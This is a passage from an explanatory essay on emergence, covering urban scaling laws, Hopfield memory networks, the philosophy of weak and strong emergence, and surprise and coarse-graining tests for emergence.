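Here N is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as its yearly number of patents, and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, doubling the population doubles Y. If β is above 1, larger cities have more Y per person, and if β is below 1, they have less.

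| Quantity | β | A city twice as large has |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 2.23 times as many |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 2.17 times as much |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | twice as much |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many |

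Bettencourt and colleagues sort such quantities into three classes. Individual needs, such as housing, grow in proportion to population. Infrastructure grows more slowly because people share it. Wealth, invention and crime grow faster, which the group attributes to contact between people. Walking speed also increases slightly with city size, with an exponent of about 0.09, which suggests that the pace of life rises too.

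Larger animals live at a slower pace. An animal's energy use grows only as the ¾ power of its mass, so an elephant has a slower heartbeat than a mouse. Bettencourt and West (2010), in *A unified theory of urban living*, found that cities' savings on infrastructure are similar to those in anthills and beehives. The faster growth of wealth and invention has no such parallel in biology. Bettencourt and West were unsure whether the pattern holds for the fastest-growing cities of China and India, where data are poor.

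If these exponents held everywhere, they would be good evidence of emergence, because they describe whole cities rather than individual residents, and nobody plans how many patents per person a city should have. But calculating them requires deciding where each city ends. Bettencourt and colleagues used official areas, defined in the United States by how many people commute to an urban core. Other countries use other rules. *On the problem of boundaries and scaling for urban street networks* (2015) gives the example of France, which counts buildings as part of the same urban area if the gaps between them are no more than 200 metres.

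Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much this decision matters in England and Wales. They divided the two countries into 8,850 wards, joined neighbouring wards whose population density exceeded a threshold, and then added the surrounding wards that sent enough commuters to these clusters. By varying the thresholds, they drew more than 20,000 maps of the same urban system.

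This raised two objections. Most quantities, including total income, grew roughly in proportion to population wherever the boundaries lay, so the expected advantage of big cities did not appear. For quantities that did not grow in proportion, such as patents, the exponent changed with the boundaries and with the minimum city size. Patents rose faster than population among cities of more than 10,000 people, but Arcaute and colleagues could not rule out proportional growth among those of more than 50,000.

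Some cities with more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had far more than its size would predict. The city's university explains this better than its population does. A later reply, *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017), rechecked income with newer data and different boundaries and again could not reject the hypothesis that income is proportional to population.

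These results count against the claim that the exponents are universal, though they don't overturn the American figures. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may distort the British pattern, because it is a hub for the whole country and outperforms everywhere else on most measures. Even in America, the exponents come from comparing different cities at roughly the same time, so they can't show that a particular city will become more inventive if its population doubles.

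### Planners, laws and residents who can see the whole

A city also has people whose job is to shape it. Even Manchester had a borough council that was starting health reforms and planning by the early 1840s. In the following decades, according to Chung (2026), local authorities used building laws to guide its growth.

It is more useful to ask whether anyone specified a given feature of a city in advance than to treat planners as just another part of the system, with limited information like everybody else. If every plan counted as a local interaction, every feature of a city would count as emergent, however it arose.

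New York's commissioners specified the size of Manhattan's blocks in 1811, so the street grid is not emergent, but they did not decide which blocks would hold theatres or banks. The urban-planning blog Emergent Urbanism describes their plan as a few simple rules within which other people built the city. Schelling found a similar effect in a version of his model with the counters in a line. When he limited how far members of a small minority could travel, they settled in smaller groups closer to where they started, though the limit did not dictate the pattern. Batty writes in *The Size, Scale, and Shape of Cities* that cities "mainly grow from the bottom up".

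A bigger problem for the comparison with ants is that residents can see the pattern. In October 1961, as Johnson recounts, New York's planning commission announced that much of the West Village was blighted and suitable for clearance. The residents read this description of their neighbourhood, organised a protest with Jacobs at its centre, and stopped the plan. Jacobs thought cities need such pressure. Lambert (2013), in *Book of the Week*, quotes her view that citizens must have "fulcrum points" where they can make their wishes count.

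People can also strengthen a pattern once they notice it. Johnson describes a part of Manchester where gay men had met discreetly since the mid-nineteenth century. People there later named it the Gay Village and began advertising its bars and shops to tourists. In Schelling's model, nobody will be the first to move into an area dominated by the other group, but a group of families could break the deadlock by agreeing to move together, which ants can't do. Local rules therefore best explain the parts of city life that people don't coordinate, and the explanation can fail once people notice the pattern and decide to act on it.

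### Memory in Hopfield's network

Neurons are closer to ants in this respect, since none of them has any information about the brain as a whole. The physicist John Hopfield asked whether a large number of very simple neurons could have a memory that no one of them has. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave each neuron only two states, 1 for firing and 0 for silent. Every pair of neurons has a connection whose strength, T, may be positive or negative. At random moments each neuron i adds up its inputs and resets its state V according to this rule:

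V_i becomes 1 if Σ_j T_ij V_j > U_i, and 0 if Σ_j T_ij V_j < U_i

The sum covers all the other neurons, and U is a threshold, which Hopfield usually set to zero. To store a set of patterns, he gave each connection the strength

T_ij = Σ_s (2V_i^s − 1)(2V_j^s − 1)

where s runs over the patterns. Each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two neurons that have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if their states differ.

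Suppose five neurons store the single pattern 1 1 1 0 0. The connections among the first three are +1, the connection between the last two is +1, and all the others are −1. The network starts from a damaged copy, 1 1 0 0 0, in which the third neuron is wrongly off. That neuron receives +1 from each of the first two, a total of 2, so it switches on. The first two each receive +1 from the other and stay on. The fourth and fifth each receive −2 and stay off. The network has restored the pattern, although each neuron only added up its inputs.

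Hopfield also explained why the network settles down. If connections have the same strength in both directions, one can define a quantity called energy:

E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j

With the threshold at zero, a neuron switches on only when its total input is positive and off only when that input is negative. Either change lowers E. Because the network has a finite number of states, E can't fall forever, and the network must stop in a state where no neuron switches. Stored patterns are such states, and a network that starts from a damaged copy usually settles into the nearest one, as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow.

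In simulations with 30 neurons and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time when five or fewer neurons were wrong. With twelve wrong, it succeeded in about a fifth of trials. The network can also settle on a pattern it never stored. When Hopfield started it from random states, about 10 per cent of trials ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

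The network can store only a limited number of patterns because they all share the same connections. In a network of 100 neurons, the pattern being recalled pushes each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of about 50, while the other patterns add random interference. With ten patterns stored, the interference is typically about 21, enough to give roughly one neuron in a hundred the wrong signal. With fifteen, it rises to about 26, and errors start to cause further errors.

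Hopfield found that about half of the memories were still well preserved at fifteen patterns, while the rest drifted to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. The physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of about 0.14 for very large networks of a closely related kind, or about 140 patterns for a thousand neurons.

The network stores each pattern across all its connections. One hundred neurons have 4,950 connections, and every pattern contributes to each of them, so nobody could read a pattern from a single connection, and cutting one would hardly matter. When Hopfield kept only the sign of each connection and threw away its strength, the network made about as many errors with nine stored patterns as it had made with twelve before.

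Real neurons are more complicated than this, but some of the simplifications are harmless. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (Hopfield, 1984) showed that the result does not depend on neurons being strictly on or off. In 1982 Hopfield had also tried random connections whose strengths differed in the two directions, as real ones do, and small networks still usually settled into stable states. So a memory could be a collective property of simple cells. Experiments on brains would have to test whether human memory works this way. The model has no bearing on consciousness, which some philosophers think no such model could explain.

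### Why learned connections differ from an ant trail

Ant colonies and brains both store the effects of past activity. Ants strengthen a trail by walking on it, and Hopfield assumed that a brain strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, an idea he took from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Both also need to forget, because ants can get trapped on an old route, as they did on the double bridge, and a Hopfield network that keeps adding patterns beyond its capacity eventually loses all of them. When Hopfield limited how strong a connection could become, new patterns gradually erased old ones and the recent memories survived.

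A trail, however, is a mark on the ground that any ant can follow, so the colony would make much the same choice if one ant replaced another. A learned connection links two particular neurons, and exchanging their connections would damage the memories. Learning also changes how a neuron responds to the same input from its neighbours, even though it still adds up inputs by the same rule.

The connections can also store many patterns at once, and a fragment of one is enough to retrieve it. A scent trail mostly reflects how many ants have passed recently, so an ant at a fork can't use it to recall last week's route. The network can keep its patterns because retrieving one doesn't change the connections, whereas ants alter the trail each time they use it.

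Hopfield stored the patterns in his network with a formula, while a brain learns its patterns from experience. Some researchers call this knowledge-in emergence, because much of the order comes from what the system has taken in. The interactions explain how the network completes a damaged pattern, but not why it has that pattern.

### What Johnson's four cases have in common

| | Ant colony | City | Brain | Software (Tracker) |
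|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Similar workers | People and firms, all different | Neurons of many types | Virtual ants with different strategies |
| Can a part see the whole? | No | Partly | No | No |
| What keeps a record of the past | Scent or recent contacts | Buildings, rents, laws, people's memories | Strengths of connections | Strategies that survive selection |
| What favours useful results | Natural selection | Markets, politics and planning, which often conflict | Natural selection and learning | A score chosen by programmers |

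In all four cases, earlier events affect later ones, and the result contains order that nobody specified in detail. The parts can be complex and different from one another. They can also be aware of the whole, although a city's residents can use what they see to change the outcome.

The cases differ most in what, if anything, makes their results useful. Evolution has shaped the rules that ants and neurons follow, and Tracker's programmers chose what to reward. A city has no single test of success, so it can become segregated even if nobody wants that.

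Tracker is also an odd member of the group. Its virtual ants do not respond to one another on the trail and affect one another only by competing to reproduce. An ant trail arises from many individuals acting together, whereas Tracker's preference for right turns evolved inside a single program. Johnson counts both as emergence because nobody wrote the result into the rules, but this merges order that comes from interaction with solutions that their makers did not foresee.

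## Weak and strong emergence

People often describe emergence as the whole being more than the sum of its parts. In one sense almost everyone agrees, because wholes have properties that their parts lack. A deck of cards, for example, has an order and a single card does not. Chalmers (2002) remarks in *Varieties of Emergence* that this kind of property is too common to be interesting. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knew everything about the parts and how they interact could work out everything about the whole.

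The words "how they interact" matter because they allow explanations to use the relations between parts. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Emergent Properties* points out that without those relations, even the pressure of a gas counts as emergent, since only the properties of single molecules may be used to explain it. With them, most examples no longer count as emergent. Any that still did would refute reductionism, the view that the parts and their laws account for everything else.

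### From Mill to Broad

The modern debate began with John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill noticed that some causes add up, as when two forces acting on a body together carry it to the place it would reach if they acted one after the other. Other causes don't, as when hydrogen and oxygen form water, which resembles neither. Mill thought the same was true of living things, and that the laws of such wholes supplement the basic physical laws without replacing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* credits George Henry Lewes with first using the word "emergence" for this position, in 1875.

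The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad defined emergence precisely in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). In his account, the characteristic properties of a whole made of parts A, B and C in a certain arrangement are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of A, B and C, both in isolation and in wholes with other arrangements. A chemical compound's property is therefore emergent only if it can't be deduced from how the elements behave separately and in every other compound, and it isn't enough that the separate elements lack the property.

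Broad thought that the same parts in the same arrangement always produce the same emergent property, so scientists can discover the connection by observation, but they can't derive it from anything more basic. He called such a connection a "trans-ordinal" law. In his best-known example, a mathematician of unlimited ability could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule but not what ammonia smells like.

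Physicists soon weakened this theory's claims about chemistry by using quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and molecular biologists later did much the same for heredity. The smell of ammonia was harder to explain because it is a conscious experience. Consciousness has since been the leading candidate for Broad's kind of emergence.

### Emergence that only a simulation can reveal

Interest in emergence revived in the 1970s, when scientists began to study complex systems in nature and on computers. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) looks for a definition that fits these scientists' use of the word without implying anything mysterious. He considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change, and external conditions such as the starting arrangement. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, "but only by simulation",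 which means applying the rule repeatedly and watching what happens.

His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells change together according to two rules:

- A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
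- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

The pattern known as a glider has five living cells, marked here with black dots:

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ○ ● ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ |
| 2 | ○ ○ ● ○ | ● ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ● ○ | ○ ● ○ ○ | ○ ○ ● ○ |
| 3 | ● ● ● ○ | ○ ● ● ○ | ● ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ● |
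| 4 | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ ○ | ○ ● ● ○ | ○ ● ● ○ | ○ ● ● ● |

In the first step, the living cell in row 1 and the leftmost one in row 3 die because each has only one living neighbour. The first cell of row 2 and the second cell of row 4 come alive because each has exactly three. Two cells also die and two come alive in each later step. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. The glider moves across the grid even though the rules specify only births and deaths and each cell stays in place.

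The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, behaves far less regularly. It spreads, emits gliders and leaves debris that keeps reacting. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the escaped gliders, its remains fit in an area of 51 by 109 cells. The limit on its growth is Bedau's standard example of weak emergence.

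Bedau also takes an example from artificial evolution. In a model by the physicist Norman Packard, agents search a grid for resources, and the genes that control their searching can mutate when they reproduce. Bedau and his colleagues added a gene that set each agent's own mutation rate. Over tens of thousands of steps, natural selection brought the rates down to between about 0.001 and 0.01. In earlier runs with fixed rates, populations had done best near the bottom of this range. In one run the researchers scrambled every agent's search genes at step 333,333. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population had no useful search genes to preserve, then fell again as it recovered. The program did not specify this response, and Bedau knew of no way to derive it without running the model.

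Weak emergence is a broad category. Bedau accepts that it may include a knife's ability to slice bread, since deriving this from the knife's molecules might well require a simulation. He says that weak emergence is meant to be common, and that scientists have to find the interesting cases.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a more serious objection from critics including Wilson (2013), who argue that a definition based on what can be derived is about knowledge rather than the world. Bedau replies that whether a shorter derivation exists is a mathematical fact that does not depend on what anyone knows. Where none exists, even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps. This answers the charge that weak emergence is subjective, but the notion remains modest, because an R pentomino's debris still consists of cells following two rules.

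### Shortcuts and their limits

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with less computation than the process itself performs. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation.

By contrast, one can predict where a lone glider will be without computing the boards in between. After 4n steps it is n cells further down and n cells further right, so after 4,000 steps it has moved 1,000 cells along the diagonal. A two-by-two block of living cells is even easier to predict because it never changes. Bedau says that one can derive the future of such patterns indefinitely far ahead. This means that a lone glider's flight, the usual textbook example of emergence in Life, does not meet his definition.

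It is usually much harder to tell whether a random board will produce a glider. Bedau shows one board that has produced no glider after 115 steps and another where a glider is forming by step 26. However, one can measure how often gliders appear within 100 steps by running many random boards. This frequency is only a limited shortcut, since it predicts how boards behave in general but not what a particular board will do.

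A process can be predictable in outline even when its details can only be found by simulating every step. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some cellular automata with no known shortcut for predicting individual cells follow simpler rules when the cells are grouped into blocks.

Some shortcuts provably don't exist. Conway showed that streams of gliders in the Game of Life can act as the logic gates of a computer, so a large enough board can carry out any computation. Alan Turing had already proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever settle down. Simulation doesn't fully solve this either, because a pattern that is still changing after a billion steps might settle on the next one.

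Turing's result rules out a method that works for every pattern, but it does not show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. Bedau concedes that he knows no proof that the R pentomino lacks one, and relies on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut for it. A claim of weak emergence is therefore usually provisional, because a mathematician could still find a shortcut.

### Chalmers on consciousness

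Strong emergence descends from Broad's idea. Under the philosopher David Chalmers's 2006 definition, quoted by the television series and website Closer to Truth, a phenomenon is strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths at that level. Gliders are not strongly emergent, because anyone with the rules and the starting board can deduce them.

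Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence: consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be a certain system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also argues that it seems possible to describe, without contradiction, a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. If both claims are right, the facts about consciousness do not follow logically from the physical facts.

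Chalmers still expects two people with identical brain states to have identical experiences. He attributes this to additional laws of nature that connect physical states with experiences, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws. *Ontological Novelty, Emergence, and the Mind-Body Problem* illustrates the difference with a creation story. On the physicalist view, the physical facts fix all the others, so God needed only to create the basic physical things and their laws and set the starting arrangement. On the emergentist view, God also had to create mental properties and the laws that connect them to matter.

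Physicalists have replies to both arguments. Many say that the scientist, on first seeing red, would gain an ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, rather than learn a new fact. They also doubt that everything we can coherently describe is possible. People could once coherently describe water that was not H₂O, but on a widely held view such water is impossible.

Shalizi argues more generally that no one could establish strong emergence, because the most anyone can report is that they have failed so far to deduce the property. Chalmers tries to get round this problem by arguing that no kind of physical information, however much scientists collect, would be enough to deduce it. The dispute therefore depends on whether one trusts such arguments about what is conceivable, and no experiment has settled that.

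### Kim's exclusion argument

If a conscious state is something more than the brain state beneath it, one can ask whether it makes any difference to what happens. Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its own parts downward causation, and thirst making an arm reach for a glass looks like an example. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in the 1990s that such influence is hard to defend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, it has five premises:

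1. Dependence: an emergent feature occurs only when some physical base occurs, and the base guarantees it by law.
2. Reality: emergent features are real.
3. Efficacy: emergent features cause things.
4. Distinctness: an emergent feature is not the same thing as its base.
5. Closure: every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

Suppose that thirst makes someone's arm move. By closure, the movement also has a purely physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the thirst depends. By distinctness, the thirst and the brain state are two different things, so the movement has two causes, each enough on its own, like a window hit by two stones at the same instant. It is hard to believe that this happens every time anyone acts on a mental state, though it may happen occasionally.

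The same problem arises if thirst causes only another mental state, such as a thought of water. That thought has its own physical base, which the earlier brain state causes. Since the base guarantees the thought, the brain state is already enough to cause the thought.

Kim's solution is to give up distinctness and say that thirst is nothing but the brain state. One objection is that creatures with quite different brains, or perhaps machines, might also be thirsty, so thirst in general can't be one type of brain state. Some philosophers therefore give up distinctness only for individual episodes. They identify each episode of thirst with a particular brain event, but keep thirst as a type that many kinds of brain event can belong to. Each movement then has one cause, which can be described either as thirst or as a brain event.

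Other philosophers reject a different premise:

- Eliminativists deny reality. On their view there are only physical features, so nothing competes with the physical cause, but they have to explain away what most people take to be obvious.
- Epiphenomenalists deny efficacy. They hold that the brain produces experiences that have no effects of their own. This fits the physics, but it implies that a person's pain plays no part in causing the belief that she is in pain.
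- Dualists about substance deny dependence, because they take the mind to be a separate thing that could exist without a physical base. They then have to explain how the two affect each other.
- Strong emergentists usually deny closure. They argue that physicists have added fundamental forces before, including the weak nuclear force, and that the basic equations of motion leave room for more. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin agreed in 1992 that such forces would be consistent with physics, but found "not a scintilla of evidence" for them.

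Another response is to accept all five premises and deny that the result is objectionable. A computer program works through the circuits that run it, and nobody thinks that the two compete as causes. Similarly, thirst might have only some of the causal powers of its base. It would still be worth citing as a cause, because the person would have reached for the glass even if her neurons had fired slightly differently, as long as she was still thirsty. This is a good account of why people explain actions by mental states, but Kim's supporters doubt that it shows thirst has any effect of its own.

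Weak emergence in Bedau's sense needs no special causal power. An ant trail steers the ants that make it, but it acts on each ant only through the scent that other ants left where she is. This apparent downward causation, the influence of the whole on its parts, consists entirely of parts influencing one another over time.

### Anderson's "More is different"

Johnson's first design principle is also the title of a well-known essay by the physicist Anderson (1972), *More Is Different*. In it, Anderson attacked the idea that only particle physicists study anything fundamental. He accepted reductionism completely, including for minds and bodies, but he denied what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that a scientist who knows the basic laws can reconstruct the universe from them.

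His central example is symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics favour neither this pyramid nor its mirror image, and the molecule reflects this symmetry by turning inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, does so at a tenth of that rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never does, and a sugar molecule from a living organism keeps its left- or right-handed form. In a large crystal, the electric charge can be shifted in one direction and would not reverse by itself within the age of the universe. As systems get larger, they can settle into states that are less symmetrical than the laws they obey. Ant colonies similarly committed to one of two equal branches.

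When Anderson writes that each level of science needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", he is making a claim about how scientists discover things. The claim could be mistaken for strong emergence, but it is compatible with everything following from the basic laws. His example of superconductivity, in which some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold, shows this. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before they did so. They needed a new idea about how electrons behave together, whereas a strong emergentist would have expected them to need a new fundamental law.

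Anderson's claim is in one respect stronger than Bedau's. He argues that sharp changes of state can be strictly defined only for a system of infinitely many particles, so a computer that started from the basic laws would have to solve the problem for an infinite system and then apply the answer to a finite object. In practice, physicists reason about the large system directly.

### A recent classification

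Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to sort these notions without relying on surprise. Their basic requirement is that a large-scale description must make correct predictions from much less information. For a glider, one can run the rules for four steps and then note its position, or note its starting position and move it one cell along the diagonal. The large-scale description passes if the two procedures agree, but they can disagree when something else is in the glider's path.

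| Type | Relation between the large-scale and small-scale descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The large-scale description predicts well without dividing the system into parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each large object consists of particular small parts, and a short formula connects them | The Earth's orbit, calculated from its centre of mass |
| 1b | Each large object consists of particular small parts, but identifying it takes something close to a full list of their states | Gliders |
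| 2 | Large-scale features depend on parts scattered across the system | Mental states, treaties |
| 3 | Large-scale features exist that the small parts do not determine | Consciousness, if it is strongly emergent |

Every type except Type 3 is weak emergence. Carroll and Parola's scheme includes gliders, but a lone glider falls outside Bedau's definition. This is because Carroll and Parola measure how long it takes to describe what a glider is, while Bedau measures how long it takes to predict what it will do.

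A theory of the small parts makes predictions about any collection of them, including a brain, and this creates a dilemma for Type 3. If the predictions are wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete, but if they are right, a strongly emergent feature seems to have no further effect. Carroll and Parola describe one way to avoid this dilemma, in which extra features affect particles only when very many of them are arranged in special ways. Experiments on a few particles at a time would then never reveal these features.

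One version of strong emergence is testable in principle, because it implies that electrons in a brain move differently from what quantum theory predicts. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect this, and many reasons to doubt it. Their objection doesn't apply to epiphenomenalists, who think that consciousness has no physical effects. But epiphenomenalists give up the idea that an emergent whole acts on its parts, which drew many defenders to strong emergence.

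### What Johnson's cases require

Explaining the behaviour of ant colonies doesn't require strong emergence. The choice formula and the difference in travel time are enough to explain the double-bridge result. Some results don't even require a simulation. Keller and Segel used ordinary mathematics to derive the point at which an even layer of slime-mould cells breaks into clusters. On a strict reading of Bedau, that threshold is therefore not weakly emergent, although it is a model case of emergence in Johnson's sense. But where each cluster forms depends on chance fluctuations that one would have to follow in detail.

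Software is the easiest case, because a program's behaviour follows from its code, its input and any random numbers it uses. Jefferson and Taylor found Tracker's preference for right turns only by running the program and examining the winner, which fits Bedau's definition well.

Weak emergence is also enough to explain the cities in Schelling's model. Real residents are conscious, however, and if Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, facts about cities that depend on what people feel would be strongly emergent too. Consciousness aside, Chalmers thinks social facts follow from physical ones.

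The same distinction applies to brains. A memory in Hopfield's network follows from the connections and the updating rule, so it is at most weakly emergent. Johnson remarks that a builder would not want a single neuron to become sentient, which implies that sentience belongs to the whole brain. Both Chalmers and his physicalist critics could accept that. Johnson does not say whether someone who knew everything about the neurons could deduce that the brain is conscious, and his argument about ants, cities and software does not depend on the answer.

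## Surprise or simpler description as the test of emergence

Bedau's definition is hard to apply because it is usually impossible to prove that a behaviour has no shortcut. Researchers judging a particular program or robot have used two more practical tests. One is whether the behaviour surprises somebody who knows how the system works. The other is whether a few summary variables predict the system's behaviour without its details. The tests often agree, but they disagree about the pressure of a gas, which summary variables can predict but which doesn't surprise anyone who knows how gases work.

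### Design, observation, surprise

When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer looks for a bug. In artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and machines, a researcher may call similar behaviour emergent and leave it unexplained. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test to discourage this. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which relies on a human judge instead of a definition. It has three conditions:

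1. Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system in a different language, L2.
3. Surprise: the causal link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The designer and the observer can be the same person.

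One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white cells. At each step it moves one cell forward. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and if it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. On an all-white grid, its first four moves blacken a two-by-two square. The fifth brings it back to a black cell, which it paints white before turning left, out of the square. For about 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular mess. Then it repeats a 104-step cycle that carries it along a diagonal, building a "highway" of constant width for as long as the program runs.

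Here L1 describes single moves, colours and turns, while L2 describes a pattern that extends over thousands of cells. Someone who knows both rules still has no obvious way to predict a highway from them, so Ronald and colleagues count the highway as emergent. It remains surprising because, although every starting pattern with a finite number of black cells that anyone has tried has ended in a highway, nobody has proved that all of them must.

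The test requires a designer, so it covers only artificial systems. Ronald and colleagues count the nest that simulated wasps build as emergent, but the test does not apply to a real wasps' nest or a real ant trail.

### Surprise that fades and surprise that lasts

An obvious objection is that surprise depends on the observer, so a system could stop counting as emergent without any change in its behaviour. Ronald and colleagues themselves give the example of a simulation of flocking birds that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading, and move towards their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and reunites behind it. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared, but may no longer pass the test because computer animators now use the technique so widely.

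Ronald and colleagues reply that people are easy to surprise, so the first reaction matters less than how quickly it fades. An observer should ask how hard it is to bridge the gap between L1 and L2. This improves the test, because a gap that remains after hard thinking is better evidence about the system than a moment's amazement. But it fits badly with their verdict on flocking, because animators' familiarity with the technique doesn't show that they can trace how three steering rules make a flock reunite. The difficulty also still depends on who is trying to bridge the gap. They suggest that researchers could write down their expectations before an experiment, which would at least make the surprise easier to check.

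A year later, Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, distinguished three degrees of surprise:

- Unsurprise is what conventional engineers aim for. An engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms has theories that predict how the building will behave.
- Unsurprising surprise stays within known bounds. The engineer expects the system to work but can't fully explain why it does, rather like someone planning their own surprise party.
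- Surprising surprise takes the observer completely aback. In engineering it is nearly always bad news.

They illustrate the last two with an imaginary face scanner at a city hall. It uses a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many connections. The scanner recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in tests. Its engineer is pleased but can't say how the connections achieve this. On its first day at the entrance, the scanner recognises 2.3 per cent. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, but can't explain the failure in terms of neurons and connections, and can only retrain the network on site.

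Ronald and Sipper (2001) conclude in *Surprise versus unsurprise* that a company should test a product much more rigorously if its design involves emergence, because no well-understood theory shows where the product will stop working. The emotion of surprise hardly matters here. They describe a neural network's behaviour as something the observer can't fully explain and can't predict without exact computation, which is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

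### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what the system does. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use a gas as their example in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They hold that any claim of emergence requires at least coarse-graining, and that it is not enough for a behaviour to surprise a human observer.

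A litre of air contains roughly 25 thousand billion billion molecules, and describing them one by one would require the position and momentum of each. In fluid dynamics, a physicist can instead divide the air into boxes that are small but still hold a great many molecules, and record only the density, average velocity and temperature in each. Molecules carry mass, momentum and energy from box to box without changing the totals, so the physicist can calculate a box's next values from its present values and those of its neighbours. The molecules collide so often that their individual positions soon stop mattering, and the physicist can forecast a draught without tracking any of them. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) illustrates the same idea with colliding balls, which it summarises by the number in each box.

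Besides being shorter, a good description screens off the details, meaning that once one knows it, the details add little to the forecast. The average speed of a thousand molecules picked from all over a room is a short description, but it won't predict a draught. Even a good description may work only under some conditions. Fluid dynamics breaks down in the extremely thin air around a satellite, where molecules travel a long way between collisions.

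Shalizi's more exact criterion is that one set of variables emerges from another if the lower-level variables determine it and it can be predicted more efficiently than they can. Efficiency here means how much one can predict relative to how much one needs to know. Shalizi has proved that thermodynamics emerges in this sense from the motion of the molecules in a simple ideal gas.

Coarse-graining, however, works for many systems, including designed ones. Someone using a pocket calculator can predict what it will display without knowing anything about its electrons, because engineers built it that way. Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call such designed behaviour emergent, and they treat coarse-graining as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. To exclude the calculator, one also has to ask how the simple level of description came about.

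Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, require more than prediction. They reserve the term "causal emergence" for structures that people can control directly, without dealing with the parts. For example, a person can get a friend to play music by asking him, without instructing his cells. Boschetti and Gray doubt that a glider in the Game of Life qualifies, because they see no way to act on it except by interfering with the program underneath.

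### Effective information in a four-state system

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also uses the term "causal emergence", but he gives it a numerical measure. In 2013 he and his colleagues compared detailed and summary descriptions of the same system by asking how much difference it makes to set the system to one state or another. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel explains the measure, effective information, with a four-state system. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system has a one-third chance of moving to each of those three states, including the one it is already in. State 4 always leads back to itself.

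To calculate effective information, one imagines setting the system to every state equally often. The information from setting it to a state s is

D(s) = Σ_e P(e|s) × log₂( P(e|s) / P(e) )

P(e|s) is the probability that the next state is e after the system is set to s, and P(e) is the average of that probability over all the settings. D(s) is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Effective information is the average of D(s) over all the states.

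| State set | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits |

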